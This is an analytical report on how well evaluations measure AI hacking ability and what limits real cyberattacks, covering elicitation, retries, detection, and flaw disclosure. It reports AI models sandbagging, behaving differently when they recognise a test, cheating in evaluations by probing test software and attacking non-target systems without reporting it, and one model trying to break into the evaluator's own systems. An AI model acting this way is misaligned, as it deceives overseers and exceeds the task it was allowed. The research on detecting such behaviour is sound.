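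The institute spent two weeks improving one model's instructions, tools and scaffold, and the model's success rate on the institute's own hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate, so a good scaffold can greatly reduce the number of tokens an attacker needs.

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, techniques of this kind can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times the computing power would. This suggests that an older model used with these techniques could match a newer one used without them.

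Testers can't try tools that don't exist yet, and Project Naptime's scaffold, which made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting flaws, came after the original test. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release. Nobody seems to have measured how much later tools typically add to a model's abilities, and this may be the hardest part of the gap to estimate in advance.

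### Further training and newer versions

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how far an attacker could improve an open-weight model without help from experts or a stronger model. They had the model attempt 54 high-school-level hacking puzzles, then trained it on the 33 transcripts in which it succeeded. The trained model did better on puzzles it hadn't seen.

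When the researchers doubled the number of training passes over the transcripts, the model's answers became less varied, which reduced its chance of solving a puzzle when it had many tries. An attacker therefore has to choose between a model that is more reliable on the first attempt and one that tries a wider range of answers.

Further training by the developer can also make the model people later use more capable than the one that was tested. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier version had failed to complete. Attackers don't control this training and benefit from it only if they get access to the newer version.

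A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap between what models show and what they can do has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, so models should have less hidden ability on similar tasks. The commenter allows that models may still underperform on messy work whose results are hard to check, and suggests estimating the worst case by assuming that, with better elicitation, they could do messy work as well as the tasks they trained on.

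That may be right for a fixed token budget, which is the case the comment mainly addresses. AISI's results show that the part of the gap due to small budgets has been growing.

### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones, has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7^5). At $10 an attempt, each success would cost about $33 on average.

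This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences for the attacker. The next table shows how the 83% changes under other assumptions, all hypothetical. The average chance of success on a first attempt is 30% in every row.

| Assumption | At least one success in five tries |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, free failures | 83% |
| The model has a 60% chance on half of all targets and no chance on the rest | 49% |
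| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the operation | 64% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the operation | 46% |
| The first failure ends the operation | 30% |

The 3 in 10 is a rough estimate. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five tries could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

Wei and colleagues explain when retries are realistic. An attacker who has a copy of a program can study it on their own computer and start again after each failure without alerting anyone. But a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords limits retries, so the attacker has to prepare in advance, for example by building a replica and practicing on it. The 83% figure is therefore reasonable for finding a flaw in software that anyone can download, but much too high for breaking into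 a network that someone is watching.

Retries can also work better than the formula implies, because a model can learn from its failures. Wei and colleagues had their model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt, which beat just trying again and was the most effective of the five methods they compared. With less than $36 of computing (8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip), they improved the success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, which implies at least 81%. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, since the baseline counts a single attempt and the improved figure counts any success among several. The puzzles were also easy, so the 40% may not carry over to harder targets.

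An attacker with a fixed budget also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model builds up its work in a persistent computer environment. Hacking is usually like this, so an attacker might do better to let one attempt run longer before starting another.

### When can testers set a ceiling?

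So far, the results establish only a minimum for what attackers could do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that protections have to go beyond the abilities a test has demonstrated, but nobody can be certain how far. In some cases, though, testers can also establish a maximum.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two ways a test could miss a dangerous ability. People might use the model more skillfully than the testers did, or the model might behave differently in the test than it does in use.

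To rule out the first, the testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. The testers' budget should also be at least as large as the attackers'. A team that stops at 2.5 million tokens hasn't matched an amateur who is willing to spend $60.

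The maximum holds only while the model and the tools around it stay the same. The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests as tools improve, and respond if they show that the model has become more dangerous. If the developer has published the weights, its testers would have to achieve as much as everyone who might work on the model in later years, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible.

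### Models that hide what they can do

A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, could hide its abilities from even skilled testers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

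Further training usually worked. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognize good answers, rewarding the model for them still recovered most of the ability, as long as its first attempts weren't too poor. *The Elicitation Game*, which used the same kind of locked model, also found that further training worked better than the other methods it compared.

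Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples, because training would then teach the model to work at their level. Another limitation is that the researchers installed the underperformance themselves. Redwood Research notes that a model that learned to sandbag on its own might do so by a different mechanism, which training might not remove as easily.

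Testers can also look for sandbagging directly. Redwood Research suggests checking whether a model falls suspiciously below the trend set by earlier models, or fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. On hacking tests, the leading models of 2026 have tended to beat earlier trends. This is some evidence against large-scale sandbagging, though a model could beat a trend and still be holding back.

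The UK AI Security Institute searched its past tests and found no open sandbagging, but in a few transcripts models identified the setting as a test and behaved differently. Its methods for detecting sandbagging were also less accurate on a more complex task with a larger model. Sandbagging therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the known elicitation gap, but the evidence is weakest for the most capable models, where sandbagging would matter most.

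Testers can usually find and fix ordinary mistakes, such as a missing tool or too small a budget. In 2025, critics argued that AI companies weren't doing enough to find and fix them.

### Were developers' own tests too weak?

Wei and colleagues looked at seven earlier assessments, including OpenAI's tests of o3 and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI counted any success within 12 attempts and Anthropic any within 30, more than many academic tests allowed. But none of the seven let a model refine its instructions after a failure, train on its own successes or improve its scaffold.

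Other critics compared scores for the same model. On some of the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier reported 0.51. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. One of Google DeepMind's models scored about 0.15 on AI research tasks when the company counted a single attempt, and about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several.

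These examples mostly concern AI research rather than weapons or hacking, but they show that an outside tester could get more than twice the score a developer reported, and that a scoring rule could change a result almost fivefold. A developer that cites low scores as evidence that a model is safe should have to show that it elicited the model's abilities well.

Practice has improved unevenly since then. Developers now let outside testers such as AISI and Irregular attack versions of their models, and AISI says leading companies are also working on better evaluation and reporting. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is working out how to tell when a budget is large enough. But in March 2026 it found that evaluators still didn't consistently report their limits on tokens, time or cost, which readers need to tell whether a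 model failed because it was weak or because it ran out of budget.

### Reasons a score can be too high

Evaluations can make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example when it has memorized published solutions. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 percentage points lower on ExploitBench's newer flaws than on the original ones. If the newer flaws are at least as hard, memorization raised its score on the original ones by at most that much, and probably less.

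A memorized exploit can still be useful to a criminal, because many organizations are slow to install security updates. Memorization therefore inflates estimates of a model's ability to attack up-to-date software more than estimates of its ability to attack outdated software.

Cheating is another source of inflated scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines it as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target and probed the testing software for answers. Constantin reports how often each model did this in 475 runs:

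| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are for attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed others. If the monitor caught every attempt, cheating could have added at most 14 percentage points to any of these models' success rates. AISI's published scores should be less inflated than that, because its staff read transcripts to check for cheating and, as far as they know, none of the published successes depended on it. Cheating has been a bigger problem in other evaluations, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI says was significantly affected.

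Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because they often didn't report their cheating. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Some cheating is itself evidence of hacking ability. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, so that it had no honest solution. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This shouldn't count as success at the original task, but a model that looks for unexpected ways in could be useful to a real attacker, who doesn't have to follow the rules of a test.

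Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute also often test models with the developer's filters switched off, so their scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model. The gap depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat. In 2025, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one leading model's protections against biological misuse. A different model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. Good safeguards can therefore keep many people out, but once the experts got past them, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

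The testers' skill can also inflate a score. If specialists spend two weeks on a scaffold, the result overstates what most criminals could do, because they won't match that scaffold. This matters less as models take over more of the work. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the model itself rewrote the instructions and improved the scaffold, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range without human help. Amateurs can also use a good scaffold that somebody else has published.

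### Which attackers could close the gap?

An amateur could afford the longer runs and the retries. Five attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens would cost about $50 at AISI's average price, and less than $300 at its highest. Harder targets would cost more. Five attempts on AISI's hardest range would come to $840 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. But most amateurs would struggle to get past a well-protected closed model's safeguards, and would have to use a weaker open-weight model instead.

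A criminal group could also pay for a better scaffold. At an assumed $100 an hour, two weeks of one specialist's time costs about $8,000, and the group could reuse the scaffold against every later target. It could also train an open-weight model further. The $36 experiment used a small model, so training a leading one would cost considerably more, but a successful ransomware gang could probably afford it. Such a group could close most of the gap for attacks it can practice offline. It would gain less against a well-monitored network, where a failed attempt may end the operation.

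A state's intelligence service could employ more specialists for longer than the testers did, build a replica of the target's network to practice on, and perhaps steal a closed model's weights, which would let it train the model without the developer's knowledge. None of the published tests comes close to that effort, so they give no upper limit on what a state could get out of a frontier model.

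## What stands between a high cyber score and a real attack?

Breaking into computers is only part of an attack. Even an attacker who gets the full ability out of a model still has to pick a victim, avoid notice and turn the result into money. Hacking scores rose steeply through 2026, but as late as September there was no sign of a comparable rise in attacks. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting a marked rise, in which attackers used cheap models against weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

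### Which parts of an attack do tests cover?

A ransomware gang, for example, locks up a company's files and demands payment. The gang first chooses a company that can pay and finds out what systems the company runs. It then gets in by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or tricking an employee. From the first machine, it has to move through the network and take control of the valuable ones without being noticed. Finally, it has to collect the ransom and spend it without getting caught.

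Published tests cover these stages unevenly:

| Stage | How well tests cover it |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Poorly. Testers usually name the target. |
| Getting in | Well for software flaws, poorly for tricking people. |
| Moving about | Well. Cyber ranges mostly test this. |
| Staying unnoticed | Poorly. There are some short evasion tasks, but no security team was watching AISI's hardest range, as Thesis9 points out. |
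| Profiting | Hardly at all. A range may end with stolen data, but not with a sale or a ransom. |

The steps of an attack that evaluations don't test are mostly ones where success is hard to score, such as choosing a lucrative victim. Nobody can realistically test another step, money laundering, without breaking the law.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Which gaps matter most depends on where attackers spend their time and money. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or reserved for experts. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has four steps:

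1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks with zero-days.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. For each bottleneck, choose tests that show whether AI makes it cheaper, for example by making the work faster, more reliable or possible for less skilled people.
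4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much a model could lower the cost of attacks.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how much work and money each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI. The researchers counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total.

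| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization (preparing malware and other tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to run them) | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation (securing lasting access) | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control (directing the captured machines) | 6.4% | 3 |
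| Actions on objectives (theft, spying or damage) | 17.6% | 5 |

These shares limit how much an attacker can save. If a stage accounts for a share s of the cost, and AI makes that stage r times cheaper, the cost of the whole attack falls to this fraction of what it was:

1 − s × (1 − 1/r)

Cutting the cost of weaponization tenfold would lower the total cost of an attack by about 32%, while doing the same for exploitation would lower it by only 9%. If AI did both for free, an attack would still cost about 54% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.8 times as many. A model can therefore become far better at the stages that tests cover well without a similarly large drop in the cost of a whole attack.

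However, the calculation assumes that the attacker could have paid for every stage without the model. For a criminal who can't write malware or hire someone who can, a model that does this work makes the attack possible rather than 36% cheaper. The estimates are for a skilled Google employee, so they probably understate how much a lack of expertise holds back an amateur.

The thirteen attacks were also exceptional, because the researchers picked them for their severity and governments carried out several of them. One case can change the averages a lot. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the last stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The shares are a reasonable guide to which stages of a major attack are expensive, but a weak guide to ordinary crime.

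Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests often left out evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside). The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded at 40% of operational security tasks, which include avoiding detection, but only about 6% of exploitation tasks. Those scores are far out of date, but they show that a model's skill at exploiting flaws can be a poor predictor of its skill at staying hidden.

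The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends that companies identify the steps that most hinder attackers and match their tests to specific attack scenarios. It still lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question.

### How likely is an attack to go unnoticed?

The simulated theft in The Last Ones takes 32 steps. If a defender has a chance d of noticing each step, and the steps are independent, then the chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed is:

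(1 − d)^32

If d is 2%, the attack goes unnoticed 52% of the time, but if d is 5%, that falls to 19%. So a defender who is slightly more alert at each step is much more likely to notice a long attack.

Retries make hiding harder. A model that averages three tries per step gives the defender 96 chances to notice a 32-step attack, instead of 32. Even if the defender had just a 2% chance of noticing each try, the model would stay hidden for the whole attack only 14% of the time.

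The calculation also assumes that every company is equally likely to notice each step of an attack. Suppose half of all companies notice each step 10% of the time and the other half notice nothing. The average is still 5%, but an attacker who picks companies at random would go unnoticed 52% of the time, almost always at the companies that notice nothing. An attacker who can tell which companies those are would go unnoticed even more often. Good monitoring therefore protects the companies that have it much more than it reduces the total number of successful attacks.

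### What does speed do to the value of noticing?

Detecting an attack prevents harm only if the defender can stop it before it finishes. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which gives a security team some time to react, but an AI agent may leave them much less.

The next table gives hypothetical examples in which the team has a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and all steps take equally long. The response time is how long the team needs to shut the attacker out after noticing a step.

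| Length of attack | Response time | Steps at which noticing is early enough | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4 hours | First 25 | 72% |
| 5 hours | 4 hours | First 6 | 26% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | None | 0% |
| 5 hours | 10 minutes | First 30 | 79% |

In every row, the team has an 81% chance of noticing the attack at some point, but its chance of noticing in time varies. A test that reported only how often defenders detected a model would not show this difference, so evaluators would also need to measure how long the model took and how quickly the defenders could respond.

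A fast attack can also be easier to detect. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the NCSC, in its account of the autumn 2026 attacks, noted that AI hacking tools generate a lot of activity that defenders can track. If this extra activity raised the team's chance of noticing each step from 5% to 20%, the team would stop the five-hour attack 74% of the time, about as often as it stops the slow one. The NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier, in which case defenders would lose this advantage.

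The last row of the table shows how much a team could gain by automating its response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding AI defenders to simulated networks. In an hour, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 20 of 30 flags on an undefended network of 30 machines. It captured 18 to 21 when an AI defender was on one machine, and none when AI defenders covered every machine.

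The defenders achieved that perfect defense by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company couldn't do that and stay in business. On a more realistic corporate network, an AI defender slowed the attack to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. Even this result may be optimistic, because the defender had a 30-minute head start and full knowledge of the network. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes one of the defending models.

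Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can because of the risk of disruption. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes his reasoning. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt often has few consequences. A defender's tool works on live systems, often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action, and a fast attack may not leave time for that. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports, but those wouldn't do much to shorten the response times in the table.

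### Motive, money and the police

Even an attacker who could break in unnoticed needs a reason to do it and a way to benefit. These limits are less rigid than the physical work of making a biological weapon, but a better model doesn't automatically remove them.

Most people with access to a capable model don't want to attack anyone. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to make those actors faster, more efficient and able to operate at a larger scale. But AI can also enable attacks by people who have a motive and lack the skill, so attacks could increase even if the number of people with a motive doesn't.

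Criminals also have to turn stolen data or access into money they can spend. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes this "cashing out" as part of the dull logistical work, along with administration and managing customers, that keeps many criminal businesses from growing. If a gang can handle negotiations and money laundering for only five victims a month, a model that breaks into 500 companies a month doesn't make the gang a hundred times richer. The gang could sell the extra access, but the buyers would face the same problem.

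The risk of arrest grows with the number of attacks. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of leading the police to the attacker, someone who carried out 100 would have a 63% chance of getting caught. A model can make each attack easier without making it safer for the criminal. The risk of arrest matters much less to hackers who work for a government, because their own police won't arrest them.

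Old methods are often good enough, too. Hughes and colleagues point to Rowhammer, a sophisticated attack that corrupts a computer's memory by accessing it repeatedly. Researchers have shown that it works, but criminals largely ignore it. Most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts and services, so a beginner may gain little from a model that writes new ones. Even frontier models tend to use simple methods when those work. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from several leading developers reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

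Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels. They found little evidence that AI had lowered the skill needed for cybercrime or seriously disrupted its business models. AI had mainly affected activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts. The paper deliberately left out governments and serious organized crime, so it doesn't cover the most capable attackers. It was published in March 2026, before the events of that autumn.

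### Did bottlenecks delay the attacks, or did frontier scores mislead?

The NCSC had warned that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws and raise the risk of widespread exploitation, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Discovery soon sped up. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably. This seemed to support the view that bottlenecks outside the model were holding attackers back.

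Two months later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that professionals built for authorized security testing, with cheap open-weight models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) identifies the most prominent framework as Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

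One explanation is that the bottlenecks only delayed the effect. The UK institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so by autumn attackers could download models roughly as capable as the best closed ones had been in spring. Attackers also needed time to learn the tools and fit them into their operations. If this explanation is right, the best models' scores are a useful early warning, and attacks in spring 2027 should start to show the capabilities those models had in autumn 2026.

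But the attacks of autumn 2026 didn't need the abilities that had raised the frontier models' scores. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the weaknesses included default passwords, missing authentication and login details that programmers had accidentally left in shared code. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said at a hacker conference in November that many groups were using older models with weak safeguards and starting a new session when an attempt failed. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organization in Argentina and gave the model only rudimentary instructions, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

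This also makes the September comparison less informative than it looked. Software patches fix flaws in code, but they don't change a default password or remove a login from a public file. The number of patches was therefore a poor guide to how many attacks of this kind to expect, whether or not defenders patch new flaws before attackers exploit them.

Cost explains the pattern better than peak ability does. An attack is worth trying if

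p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth after laundering and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that V is $10,000. If a specialist has to work for 20 hours at $100 an hour, each attempt costs $2,000, so the attack pays only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. At $10 an attempt, roughly what AISI and Irregular's long runs cost, it pays if it succeeds more than 0.1% of the time. An attacker with thousands of possible victims can therefore profit from a mediocre model, even after adding something for the risk of arrest.

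Frontier scores seem to have been mostly the wrong predictor for this wave of attacks. The delay probably came from attackers' lack of convenient scaffolds and experience with them, rather than from waiting for a more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nearly every company treats finding zero-days as a major threshold. That makes sense for attacks on well-protected targets, but a company watching only for zero-days would have missed what changed in autumn 2026.

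The NCSC's observations are good evidence about common attacks but very weak evidence about the rarest and most skilled ones. Investigators are most likely to recognize AI in attacks that are noisy and use well-known frameworks. An intelligence service that used a frontier model carefully against a few valuable targets might leave no sign of AI, or of any attack at all. Frontier models' scores could still be the right measure for attacks this skilled.

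To predict common attacks, evaluators could run cheap open-weight models with public scaffolds against ordinary, badly maintained networks and report the cost of each successful break-in. They would need to repeat the test whenever a popular new scaffold appeared, even if no new model had come out.

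## Is finding software flaws offense or defense?

In 2026, AI models began finding software flaws faster than people could fix them. Finding a flaw doesn't help either side until an attacker turns it into an exploit or a defender writes a fix and gets people to install it.

| Ability | Who benefits | How well tests cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Whoever can act on it first | Mostly in combination with exploitation |
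| Proving that it is exploitable | Attackers, but also defenders deciding what to fix | Well |
| Writing a fix | Mainly defenders, though a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was | Occasionally |
| Getting the fix installed | Defenders | Hardly at all |

A single score often mixes these abilities. In a capture-the-flag task, a model usually has to find a weakness and then exploit it, so a failure doesn't show which step it couldn't do. Tests also focus heavily on offense. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and only one focused explicitly on defense. In that benchmark, a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules for detecting them.

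An earlier competition did score fixes. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and tried to repair them. The systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

That summer, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google's threat intelligence staff had given the agent a lead, and Google said it got the flaw fixed before attackers could use it. This discovery clearly helped defenders, because attackers already knew about the flaw.

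### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, one of which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. At launch, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unaddressed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

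By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published figures for each stage of the work:

| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
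| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows aren't strictly subsets of one another, because Anthropic reported some flaws at maintainers' request without assessing them first. But the drop is steep. Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Many reports were recent, so the figure should have risen since. The table also doesn't show how many users installed the 75 patches, which protect only those who install them.

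Flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them also own the code. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's scanning tool with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed.

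### Was Mythos Preview better at finding or at exploiting?

Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation. On its index of cyber benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in discovery was much harder to establish. Epoch AI knew of no test of finding source-code flaws that leading models hadn't saturated, so it looked at how many flaws organizations recorded. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a large rise in spending, since Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

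The case of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, supports this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. One program isn't conclusive evidence, though, and curl may have had few flaws left to find.

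Skill at exploiting flaws, which looks the most offensive in a benchmark, can still make finding them more useful to defenders. A model that can build a working exploit has shown that the flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms, which are one of defenders' main bottlenecks. Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery comes from this.

### The PHP flaws

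The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had already come up in a 2024 audit. PHP's security team worried that a fix would break existing software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

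In 2026, the security company Calif audited PHP as part of an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. At least one of the two flaws had been discovered two years earlier, but little came of that until Calif proved an attacker could use it, which led to a fix within about two months.

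The maintainers gave the largest web hosts the fixes before releasing them publicly. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this with helping to prevent a wave of mass hacks, and none had occurred by October 30. The flaws were also hard to exploit, which probably helped.

But attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches were released, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Either somebody stole the details or another group found the flaws independently.

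After the fixes came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in the meantime, so defending against the attacks also disrupted services.

### How many users are exposed when the exploit arrives?

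A published fix tells attackers what changed in the code, and they can work backward from it to the flaw. Suppose half of the remaining users update every h days, and attackers have an exploit e days after the fix comes out. The share of users still exposed at that moment is:

2^(−e/h)

If half of the remaining users update every 30 days and the exploit takes one day, then 2^(−1/30), or about 98%, are exposed. The average user then runs vulnerable software for this many days after the exploit exists:

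(h / ln 2) × 2^(−e/h)

The table varies both numbers.

| Half of remaining users update every | Exploit appears after | Exposed at that point | Average exposure per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 98% | 42 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 22 days |
| 30 days | 90 days | 13% | 5 days |
| 3 days | 1 day | 79% | 3.4 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% | 0.7 days |

When AI cuts the time to an exploit from 30 days to one, average exposure roughly doubles. Cutting it further, from a day to an hour, makes almost no difference, because very few users have updated within a day. Faster updating has a much larger effect. With a one-day exploit, average exposure would fall by more than 90% if half of the remaining users updated every 3 days instead of every 30.

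Giving some users the fix early also helps. If hosts with 60% of all servers updated before the public release, 39% of servers would be exposed after a day instead of 98%. The 60% figure is hypothetical, but PHP's maintainers used the same approach.

### When does finding more flaws help defenders?

Publishing the fix causes the 42 days of exposure, so finding the flaw is worthwhile only if leaving it alone would have done more harm.

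Suppose that no defender finds the flaw. Attackers find it with probability q and use it for 90 days before anyone notices. A fix then comes out, and users take the same time to install it as before, but this time the exploit already exists. The expected exposure is:

q × (90 + 43) = 133q days

The defender's discovery reduces exposure if 133q is more than 42, so q must be above about 32%. If half of the remaining users instead update in each three-day period, q only has to be above about 4%. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders most where updates are quick, as they usually are for web browsers. For slowly updated equipment, finding a flaw that no attacker would have found can make users less safe.

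The threshold depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every published fix leads to an exploit, but attackers ignore many of them. If they exploited only one in ten, the threshold for slow updaters would fall from 32% to about 3%. The second is that a day of secret use does as much harm as a day of public use, but attackers often save a secret flaw for a few valuable targets, while anyone can use a published one. If a day of secret use did only a tenth as much harm on average, the threshold would rise to 81%.

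AI makes it riskier to publish a fix, because attackers can turn it into an exploit sooner, but also riskier to leave a flaw alone, because attackers are more likely to find it themselves. Once developing an exploit takes only a day, only the second risk can grow much further. That favors finding and fixing flaws, provided that somebody also works on getting the fixes installed.

### Will defenders run out of flaws to fix?

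Optimists argue that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders who keep fixing them will eventually win. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects that AI could shift the balance toward defenders in the long term if investment and coordination continue. In the near term, it expects attackers to benefit more, partly because installing patches takes coordination and care and is hard to speed up.

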